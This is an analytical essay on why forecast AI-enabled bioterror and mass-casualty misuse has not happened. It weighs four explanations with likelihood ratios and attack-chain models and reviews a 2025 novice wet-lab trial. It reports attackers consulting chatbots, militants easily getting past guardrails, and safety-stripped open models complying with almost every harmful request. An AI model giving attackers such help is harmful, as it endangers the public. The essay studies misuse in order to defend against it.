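# Why Predicted AI Misuse Catastrophes Have Not Happened: Observations That Would Separate the Explanations

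## Four explanations for the absence of AI misuse catastrophes

Since about 2023, biosecurity specialists, researchers and the heads of AI companies have warned that AI could let individuals or small groups kill on a scale that once required a state. The computer scientist Bill Joy made a similar argument in 2000 about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applied Joy's argument to large language models in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

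The early warnings about AI misuse were concrete. In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into the White House. They held the ingredients of a potential pandemic agent, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. That year, Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students with no scientific training to plan a biological attack using chatbots. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes their conclusion that such models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible". *Catastrophic AI misuse*, by 80,000 Hours, gives the broadest version of the prediction, that a country, a group or an individual could use AI-created weapons to cause a global catastrophe.

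As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an attack of this kind. People who study the question give four explanations:

- **Bottleneck:** attacks fail at a step AI does not help with, such as laboratory skill, materials or delivery.
- **Safeguard:** AI could help attackers, but developers' refusals, monitoring and account bans stop it.
- **Low demand:** very few people want to cause mass harm, and most who do keep to familiar weapons.
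- **Not yet:** models have not been capable enough for long enough, and harm will follow once they are.

### What has happened and what has not

In these warnings, a misuse catastrophe means mass deaths or comparably severe damage that people cause by deliberately using AI to do harm. The definition excludes ordinary crime, including fraud of any size, as well as armies' use of AI in war and accidents in which a system does damage nobody intended. Misuse catastrophes could happen in different ways. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic, and leaves anthrax and state programmes to separate analysis.

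People have used AI in killings. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists' use of technology, has logged over thirty publicly known cases of terrorism or mass violence in which it says the people involved used AI as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths, according to a notice that Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, circulated in July. One case is the November 2025 explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported that the Al Qaeda-aligned plotters had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT. Another possible case is the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight victims died. The magazine Mother Jones later published what it described as the shooter's conversations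 with ChatGPT, but did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026).

Other researchers have found the same pattern. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, listed a bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a stabbing at a Finnish school and a foiled plot in Singapore among the year's cases. In *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova counted at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

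Whether an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack has happened depends on how many deaths the term requires. With a low enough threshold, Tumbler Ridge may already qualify. A threshold of a hundred deaths in one attack would exclude every case on Tech Against Terrorism's list, and the warnings concerned thousands or millions of deaths. These attackers also used guns, knives and homemade bombs, which killed people long before chatbots existed. The counts show that an attacker consulted AI, which is much weaker than evidence that the attack would have failed without it.

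### Models, safeguards and uplift

Most people use hosted models, which run on a provider's computers. The provider can therefore see requests, refuse them and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model privately and alter it. The developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or take them back.

Safeguards are the measures a developer or host takes to prevent harmful use. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, lists training for harmlessness, refusal techniques, and monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic has added a classifier, a second program that looks for and blocks bioweapon-related output. Amodei puts the classifier's cost at close to 5% of the total expense of running some models. Safeguards vary widely in how well they work. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts drawn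 from real terrorist uses to 27 leading models, and judged that around a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. The 2023 student exercise could not measure uplift because it had no group that worked with only a search engine.

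### Steps that AI does not reach

Peppin and colleagues gave the most careful early account of the bottleneck explanation in December 2024. They described a biological attack as a chain of steps. Someone forms an intention, then an idea, turns the idea into biological data such as a genome, turns the data into a living organism, grows and tests it, and disperses it. Chatbots help mostly with the early steps. The later ones require equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people usually learn by doing and find hard to write down. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access.

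They also argued that AI gave only slight help with the early links. In a RAND Corporation exercise with 45 participants, groups with a chatbot and the internet wrote attack plans that did not score statistically significantly better than those of groups with the internet alone. OpenAI tested 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates and also found no significant gain. This evidence is now out of date because it comes from models of the GPT-4 generation. The argument from the chain does not depend on any particular model and has held up better. Panjabi (2026) repeated it in October in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, writing that a protocol written by a model still needs a person who can carry it out, and that AI "has not yet dissolved" the need for synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

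The 1995 Tokyo subway attack offers some support for the bottleneck explanation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the subway, killing 14 people. The cult had planned to spray it, which could have killed hundreds or even thousands. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, attributed the lower death toll to the cult's failure to work out where and how to release the agent. The cult's chemists had succeeded in making sarin, but the plan failed at delivery. The example also poses a problem for the bottleneck explanation, because choosing a place and a method is partly planning, which chatbots do well.

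The main dispute is over whether AI can help with the later links. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, who hold that the remaining barriers "are falling apart" as biotechnology advances. Amodei expects a model to coach an ordinary person through weeks or months of work, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, doubts that tacit knowledge is as hard to put into words as its name implies. He suggested to Transformer that people may call it tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, a limit that does not apply to a language model. Even if he is right, the person still has to do the physical lab work, such as pipetting.

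### Safeguards that hold

AI developers are the group most likely to hold the safeguard explanation, and the strongest case for it starts with their own tests. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, including the classifier. By January 2026 he thought models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering but not biology through the whole process of producing a bioweapon. If the tests are right, something is preventing that capability from being used, and the filters are an obvious candidate.

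There is also direct evidence that safeguards catch people. In autumn 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models and banned the accounts, including that of a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Panjabi observed that many readers of such a disclosure conclude that "the safeguards worked", and he thinks this overlooks what the AI could and could not have done for that person. A ban shows that the provider noticed a user, but not what the user intended or was capable of, so it isn't enough to conclude that the ban prevented an attack.

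Safeguards have a poor record against conventional violence. According to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, OpenAI blocked the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack but did not alert the police. A Cambridge University project interviewed militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using chatbots heavily to improve their explosives and tactics. ICCT's researchers take the interviews as proof of how easily terrorist groups get past the chatbots' guardrails. Defenders of the safeguard explanation can fairly answer that developers guard biology far more tightly than questions about guns or explosives, but that is true only of hosted models whose developers add the extra protection.

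### Few people who want to

Manheim told Transformer that terrorism is rare because most people do not want to commit it. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that people who have the skill do not necessarily want to use it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

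These figures are good evidence about people with training, but AI would empower people without it. Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that people with the ability tend to lack the motive. Someone who can make a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose. Exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and serial bomber, are rare. A model that gave a virologist's ability to anyone who asked would break that pattern, and the restraint of actual virologists would no longer be enough to prevent an attack.

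Amodei nonetheless calls a version of low demand "the best objection" to his own view. Violent loners may find biology unappealing because a pathogen may infect the attacker, cannot easily be aimed at a chosen enemy, and doesn't suit military fantasies. The work would also take months, and most disturbed people lack the patience. He considers this flimsy protection because motives can change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers do plan patiently, and an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". The thirty-odd known cases are consistent with low demand, since every attacker chose a familiar weapon. But they would look the same if some of those attackers had preferred a worse weapon and found it too difficult, or had asked an AI for help and been refused.

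### Not good enough for long enough

Amodei also holds the not-yet explanation most clearly. He says sceptics have retreated as models improved. In 2023 they argued that chatbots added nothing to a Google search, and later that chatbots supplied theory but no practical help. Other developers' statements have shifted in the same direction. In December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. By autumn 2026 Bill Gates was warning that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including the ability to support a biological attack. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), written after scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses, still treats AI-enabled bioweapons as something to stop before they become "demonstrably effective".

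The not-yet explanation depends on time as well as capability. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as it becomes widely possible, and expects the danger to build up "across millions of people and a few years". If the relevant capability arrived around mid-2025, eighteen months without an attack is roughly what he should expect, so the record to date is barely evidence against him. But anyone can rescue a failed forecast by moving the date, so the explanation can be tested only if its holder names a capability and a delay. If there has still been no attack by 2030, and models far past that level are in wide use, his version would be hard to defend.

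### How the explanations combine

An attack needs a willing person, a capable model that will cooperate, successful physical work and an effective release. It fails if any one of these is missing, so all four explanations can be true together. The explanations also affect each other. Months of laboratory work, or a filter that adds weeks of frustration, discourage people who might have tried something quicker, which makes either obstacle look like low demand.

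The bottleneck and not-yet explanations are the easiest pair to confuse. Under the bottleneck explanation, even a much better chatbot could not remove the obstacle, whereas under the not-yet explanation, the next models may remove it even though models so far have not. Panjabi's phrase "not yet dissolved" is compatible with both, as is Peppin and colleagues' description of biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

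Different harms may also need different explanations. Computer intrusion requires no wet laboratory and attracts many people who want money or secrets, so two of the usual obstacles are weak or absent. AI-led cyberattacks had already happened at scale when Amodei wrote, some of them state espionage, and attacks with AI agents rose sharply in autumn 2026. If they have caused no mass deaths, one reason may be that breaking into computers seldom kills anyone. Biological attacks could do enormous harm, but Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge held people back.

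### What follows from each explanation

The same quiet record supports quite different forecasts, and different uses of money and law.

| Explanation | What to expect as models improve | Where effort would do most good |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Little change until machines or hired services take over the hands-on work | Screening of DNA orders, checks on laboratory services, public health |
| Safeguard | Attacks become possible once an unguarded model matches the guarded ones | Rules that keep every developer's filters in place, caution over releasing weights |
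| Low demand | A small risk each year that depends more on people than on models | Finding the few who intend harm |
| Not yet | Attacks follow after a delay | Defences and warning signs agreed in advance |

Some measures, such as screening DNA orders, make sense under several of the explanations. Screening is far from complete. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. American law does not require suppliers to screen orders, and as of October 2026, a Senate bill that would require it had not advanced since January. Manheim believes the vast majority of useful steps against biological risk have nothing to do with AI.

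The explanations differ on whether safeguards are worth keeping. If low demand or a bottleneck explains the absence of catastrophes, developers are paying for filters that prevent little and get in the way of legitimate biologists. If the filters explain it, a company that takes the absence as proof of safety and drops its filters will remove the protection that was working. Amodei fears that competition pushes companies to drop their classifiers, because each saves money by doing so whatever the others do.

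Panjabi would decide in advance which observations should change policy, and what the response to each should be. He is watching for a person without advanced training who uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert, for an AI-generated sequence of concern in an order to a DNA supplier, and for proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Panjabi writes that nothing followed when Gates announced that AI had crossed a threshold, because nobody had decided beforehand how to respond.

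## What each explanation predicts, and how to weigh an observation

Panjabi's advice to decide beforehand which observations should matter applies to the four explanations as well as to policy. Intelligence analysts have a method for this called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, described in the CIA handbook *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer 1999). The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works across each row, asking how probable that piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.

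Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help us choose between them. Heuer's example is a fever, from which a doctor can infer that a patient is ill but not much about which illness it is. Likewise, people proposed all four explanations to account for the absence of AI misuse catastrophes, so that absence fits all four, and we need other observations to choose between them.

### Six observations

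If a firm prediction fails, the explanation is badly weakened. A moderate prediction can fail without doing much damage, and a weak one describes only a tendency. The predictions in the table below follow from each explanation, but people who hold an explanation may not accept every prediction listed for it.

| Observation | Bottleneck | Safeguard | Low demand | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of models without safeguards | Attempts, but no mass-casualty success (firm) | Serious harm gathers there once those models are capable (firm) | Hardly anyone uses them to seek mass harm (firm) | No more harm than from equally capable hosted models (moderate) |
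| Trend in uplift | Grows for knowledge and planning, stays flat at the blocked step (firm) | Already large when testers switch safeguards off (firm) | No prediction | Small at first, then growing (firm) |
| Wet-lab results | Novices keep failing, even with better models (firm) | Novices succeed with an unguarded model (moderate) | No prediction | Novices fail with early models and succeed with later ones (firm on direction, weak on date) |
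| Demand in criminal markets | Some demand for materials and hired skills (weak) | People pay for unguarded models, some of them for weapons work (moderate) | Buyers want fraud and theft tools, almost never mass-casualty weapons (firm) | Demand grows as the tools improve (weak) |
| Harm in purely digital crimes | Rises, because no physical step is in the way (moderate) | Rises mainly through unguarded models (moderate) | Rises where there is money to make (firm) | Rises once models are good enough (firm on direction, weak on date) |
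| Harm rising with capability | Catastrophic harm stays flat until AI or machines take over the blocked step (firm) | Follows the ability of open-weight models (firm) | Little connection (moderate) | Follows the ability of the best available models, after a delay (firm on direction, weak on date) |

The low-demand explanation, that very few people want to kill thousands, makes no prediction about uplift or laboratory work, because trials give recruits a task regardless of their motives. If every novice in a trial succeeded, the result would be strong evidence against the bottleneck explanation, provided the trial included the step that supposedly stops attackers, but it would give no reason to doubt low demand.

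All four explanations predict a rise in digital crime, so a rise alone would not help distinguish between them. It would be more useful to know which models the criminals used and when the increase began.

Attacks alone make it hard to tell low demand from the bottleneck. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, points out that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it may leave attackers' preference for familiar weapons unchanged. If that is right, AI will turn up in more and more conventional plots without a rise in biological attacks. We would also see no rise if people were trying to make biological weapons and failing in the laboratory. The two explanations differ on whether anyone is trying, so failed attempts, purchases and arrests are more useful evidence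 than a count of successful attacks.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Suppose an observation is 50% likely if the safeguard explanation is true and 10% likely if the bottleneck explanation is true. The ratio is 5, so making the observation multiplies the odds of the safeguard explanation relative to the bottleneck explanation by 5. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

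How strongly an observation favors one explanation over another depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains. An observation with a 1% chance under one explanation and a 0.2% chance under the other is as strong as one with chances of 50% and 10%, because both ratios are 5 to 1. A surprising event is therefore not always strong evidence, because it may be equally unlikely under every explanation.

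As an illustration, suppose someone gives each of the four explanations a probability of 25%, and then attacks rise soon after a capable open-weight model comes out. Under the bottleneck and low-demand explanations, this would be mostly coincidence, so each gets a likelihood of 0.1. The safeguard explanation gets 0.5 because attackers now have a capable model that nobody monitors. The not-yet explanation also gets 0.5, simply because the model they have is capable.

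| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of the rise | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8% |
| Safeguard | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 42% |
| Low demand | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8% |
| Not yet | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 42% |

The products add up to 0.3, and dividing each one by 0.3 gives that explanation's new probability. The combined probability of the bottleneck and low-demand explanations has fallen from 50% to about 17%. The safeguards and not-yet explanations are still equally probable, because the observation was equally likely under both.

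The conclusion also depends on a person's starting view. Someone who began with 70% on low demand and 10% on each of the others would end with about 39% on low demand, 28% each on safeguards and not-yet, and 6% on the bottleneck. This person reaches a different conclusion from the undecided one, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

The calculation assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but several obstacles can exist at once. One way to handle this is to read each explanation as a claim about the main obstacle, the one whose removal would raise the risk most.

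Determining the likelihoods is a harder problem. Some statisticians, known as likelihoodists, accept a likelihood only when the hypothesis fixes its exact value. They would accept one for "this coin lands heads 65% of the time" but not for "this coin lands heads more than 65% of the time". None of the four explanations is precise enough to meet this standard. For example, "safeguards stop attackers" could mean that filters stop half of all attempts or nearly all of them, and some versions of each explanation are too vague to test at all.

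The figure of 0.5 is therefore a judgement, and part of the result depends on it. With 0.3 for safeguards and 0.7 for not-yet, their probabilities become 25% and 58%, while the bottleneck and low demand stay at 8% each. The observation still counts against the bottleneck and low demand, but safeguards and not-yet are no longer tied.

### The timing test

To break that tie, we need an observation for which the safeguards and not-yet explanations make different predictions. Developers usually reach a new level of capability first with a hosted model, and an open-weight model catches up some time later. In the interval, attackers can use the capability only through a provider that can refuse them. This makes the interval a natural experiment, a real-world change that separates cases roughly as an experimenter would.

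If safeguards are preventing harm, harm should stay low when a capable hosted model is released and rise when an open-weight model matches it. If harm has been low only because models lacked the capability, it should rise with the first capable model, whether hosted or open-weight, which will normally be the hosted one. Under the bottleneck and low-demand explanations, harm should change little after either release.

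The undecided person from the example is now at 42% on safeguards and 42% on not-yet. They look back and find that attacks did not rise while only hosted models were capable. Suppose, again for illustration, that the probability of this was 0.8 under safeguards, 0.2 under not-yet, and 0.9 under both the bottleneck and low demand. Safeguards then rise to about 59% and not-yet falls to 15%, with 13% each for the bottleneck and low demand. Safeguards are now about four times as likely as not-yet, whereas the two were equally likely after the rise alone.

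Misuse does sometimes concentrate on models without safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), altered open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That crime has eager offenders and requires no laboratory work, so the finding is weak evidence about weapons. It also concerns which tools offenders choose, while the timing test requires data on when total harm rose.

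Delay is probably the worst of the test's several practical problems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) separates the development of a capability from its diffusion to users, their use of it, the initial harm and the wider impact. Time can pass between any two of these stages. If the typical delay is longer than the interval between the hosted and open-weight releases, the open-weight model will be released before misuse of the hosted one has had time to cause visible damage.

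A standard formula shows how much this matters. If something happens at a constant rate λ, the chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − exp(−λt). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses this formula to model how long different groups take to obtain a substitute for a restricted model. It can also describe the wait between a model's release and a rise in attacks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured an interval of four to seven months for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Suppose the interval is five months, and the chance of seeing no rise in attacks during it is 95% under the safeguards explanation. If attacks follow a capable model after twelve months on average, the chance of no rise under the not-yet explanation is 66%, and the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. If attacks follow after two months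 on average, that chance falls to 8% and the ratio rises to about 12. The test therefore suits computer crime, where an attacker can put a new model to work quickly, much better than biology, where the work takes months.

Sometimes there is hardly any interval between the release of a guarded model and an unguarded one of similar ability, so both explanations predict a rise at almost the same time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model.

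Attackers also differ in their access to models. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, who may steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one, from opportunistic ones, who depend on whatever is freely available. His baseline assumes that a sophisticated adversary needs about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, which means 38% would have one within six months. A rise before the open-weight release could therefore come from sophisticated adversaries even if safeguards were stopping everyone else. Hosted safeguards that leak would have the same effect.

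A rise in attacks after an open-weight release can also mislead, because low prices may explain it as much as missing safeguards do. Open-weight models are often cheaper. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a long run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Comparing offenders who had already been paying for hosted models with those who had not would help separate the two explanations.

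### An attack as a chain of steps

The bottleneck explanation depends on multiplying probabilities. When an attack needs several steps in succession, its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this to cyberattacks and biological attacks. The figures below are illustrative, and the four steps are simplified.

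| Situation | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Release | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.03% |
| AI helps with planning | 90% | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.09% |
| AI helps with laboratory work | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.3% |
| AI helps with both | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.9% |

Help with planning triples the chance of success, but only from 3 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. With ten serious attempts a year, the average wait for a successful attack would fall from about 330 years to about 110. Even if AI made planning, materials and release certain to succeed, the total chance would be only 1%, because laboratory work would still succeed just 1% of the time. Planning began at 30%, so perfect help with it could at most roughly triple the total, while perfect help with laboratory work could raise it a hundredfold.

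Whether a tripling counts as "little" depends on the stakes. It would be almost impossible to detect in the record of attacks, but it triples the expected number of deaths, which is a large increase for an attack that might kill a million people. Some of the disagreement between people who emphasise bottlenecks and people who emphasise AI's help may arise because they accept the same row of the table but focus on different numbers in it.

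Help with both planning and laboratory work makes success thirty times as likely and shortens the average wait to about eleven years. Experts interviewed by GovAI made the same point about layers of defence, saying that removing one adds less risk when the others are strong and that removing several multiplies the effect. Many also thought that no single technical step would block every attempt.

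GovAI's own model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the education and money to try
- the share who could succeed in the laboratory
- the share who would also get past practical obstacles such as DNA screening and the police
- the share who want to do it
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The low-demand explanation is that only a small share of people want to cause a catastrophe. The other three explanations are mostly about the shares who could succeed, and why AI has not raised them. From the absence of catastrophes, we can infer that the product of these shares is small, but not which of them makes it small.

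The factors also affect each other, because people drop out of long projects. GovAI estimated from past plots and expert surveys that each doubling of the time required roughly halves the number of would-be attackers who keep going. Of those willing to spend one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. If AI cut a project from a year to three months, about four times as many would persist to the end, even if it made nobody more skilled at any step. This would look like a rise in demand in the record.

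Chain models can also make attacks look harder than they are. Anterola and colleagues point out that some steps can be done in several ways and fail only if every way fails. Three independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 49% chance that at least one works, so a model that counts only one route greatly underestimates the chance of success. Skills are also correlated. If 10% of people can do one laboratory step and 10% can do the next, multiplying gives 1% who can do both, but the share is 10% if they are the same people.

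Some steps rarely fail outright but can be done well or badly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of reconnaissance before a computer intrusion, where the quality of what the attacker finds affects every later step. In a simple chain model, Aum Shinrikyo's planning would count as a success, even though flaws in the plan spoiled the release. AI help with planning might likewise appear in such a model as higher success rates at later steps.

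The estimates in such models vary enormously. Olvera describes how two specialists estimated how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes, each starting with a large population and narrowing it in steps. Matt Sharkey of RAND arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, while Michael Montague, who started with a larger group, arrived at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one late laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person using a lab at night.

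Researchers can correct wrong estimates about computer crime using records of attempts, successes and losses. Anterola and colleagues say that no such records are available for sophisticated biological attacks, so estimates about them remain structured expert opinion. They think the physical barriers hold for now but are weakening as laboratory automation and biological design tools improve. If so, a bottleneck that was real in 2024 would need checking again in 2027.

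### What silence can rule out

The chain gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. Multiplying it by the number of attempts a year gives a yearly rate of successful attacks, r, which we can use to calculate how surprising a quiet period is. If we divide t years into n short slices, the chance of a successful attack in each slice is about rt/n. The chance of no successful attack in all t years is then about (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−rt) as the slices get shorter.

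| Attacks per year (r) | No attack in 1.5 years | No attack in 3.5 years | No attack in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 22% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Roughly three and a half years have passed since the warnings of 2023, and a year and a half since mid-2025, when Amodei thought models had begun to give real help.

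The usual convention is to exclude a rate if it would produce a gap this long no more than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt = 3.0, so t years without an attack exclude rates above about 3/t at 95% confidence. Three and a half years exclude rates above roughly 0.9 attacks a year, and a year and a half excludes rates above two a year. Excluding a rate of 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack.

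Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a drug trial has had, replacing the number of years with the number of patients. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, a year and a half with no observed attacks is no reason to think that two attacks a year are likely.

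*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. An attack that killed thousands would be hard to miss, though investigators might not learn that AI had helped. The length of observation is the bigger problem, because the years before models were capable are not evidence of what capable models do.

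The formula also assumes a constant rate, whereas the not-yet explanation predicts a rising one. If the rate climbs steadily from zero to R over t years, the expected number of attacks is only Rt/2, so observing no attacks excludes final rates above 6/t. After a year and a half, that limit is four attacks a year.

The absence of attacks is some evidence of safety, and a likelihood ratio measures how much. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far when it says of open-weight models that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". If the two possible rates are 0.01 and 0.3 attacks a year, a year and a half without an attack favours the lower rate by about 1.5 to 1, and ten years would favour it by about 18 to 1. GovAI's rates are both low, at 0.15% a year without AI's help and 1.0% with it, so even three and a half years without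 an attack favour the lower rate by only about 1.03 to 1.

Failed attempts can be much more informative than successful ones, because they should be more common. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and successful attacks happen at a rate of 0.1 a year, there must be about ten attempts a year. If the police or AI companies notice half of them, the chance of a year with no known attempt is exp(−5), or 0.7%, while the chance of a year with no successful attack is 90%. A year without known attempts would therefore be strong evidence that few people are trying. A steady run of known failures would point to a bottleneck or to safeguards, depending on where the attempts broke down.

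## The 2025 laboratory trial of novices with chatbots

Researchers cannot watch would-be attackers fail in private, but they can give volunteers a harmless version of the laboratory work and see where they get stuck. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran such a trial with 153 beginners in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Four of the 77 people who had both chatbots and the internet completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

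Some readers concluded that a lack of hands-on skill stops novices, as the bottleneck explanation holds. Others concluded that the chatbots of mid-2025 were not good enough. The headline numbers fit both conclusions. The participants' notebooks and chat transcripts are more useful. They show that about half of the chatbot users who started one of the core tasks went to the bench with a plan that could not have worked.

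### Eight weeks of laboratory work

Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attended 39 sessions of four hours each. All of them took a four-hour course in using chatbots before a statistician randomly assigned them to an internet group or an AI group. The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. The AI group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers.

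The trial had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together, the tasks model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce on its own. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

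The researchers decided before the trial that their main measure would be whether a participant completed all three of cell culture, cloning and virus production, since someone who fails at any of them cannot build a virus.

The participants had some advantages over an attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to buy anything or hide, and did each task separately. The cloning was also simpler than in a real project. But they could not ask another person for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks.

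### Results by task

The percentages below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary. The ratios and P values come from Hong and colleagues. A P value here is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
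| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

None of these differences reaches the usual threshold of P = 0.05. Cell culture comes closest, and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without succeeded at cell culture, a difference that passes the threshold (P = 0.025). But the researchers compared the groups on many measures and did not adjust for that, so one result of this strength could easily be luck. The gap in virus production looks even less reliable, because ten people in each group reached the intermediate milestone for that task.

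The AI group did get further on average. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the fourth, so one early lead can show up in several steps. The researchers' model of progress accounts for this and puts the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

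Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from moderate harm to a large benefit, though the researchers estimated about an 85% probability of some benefit.

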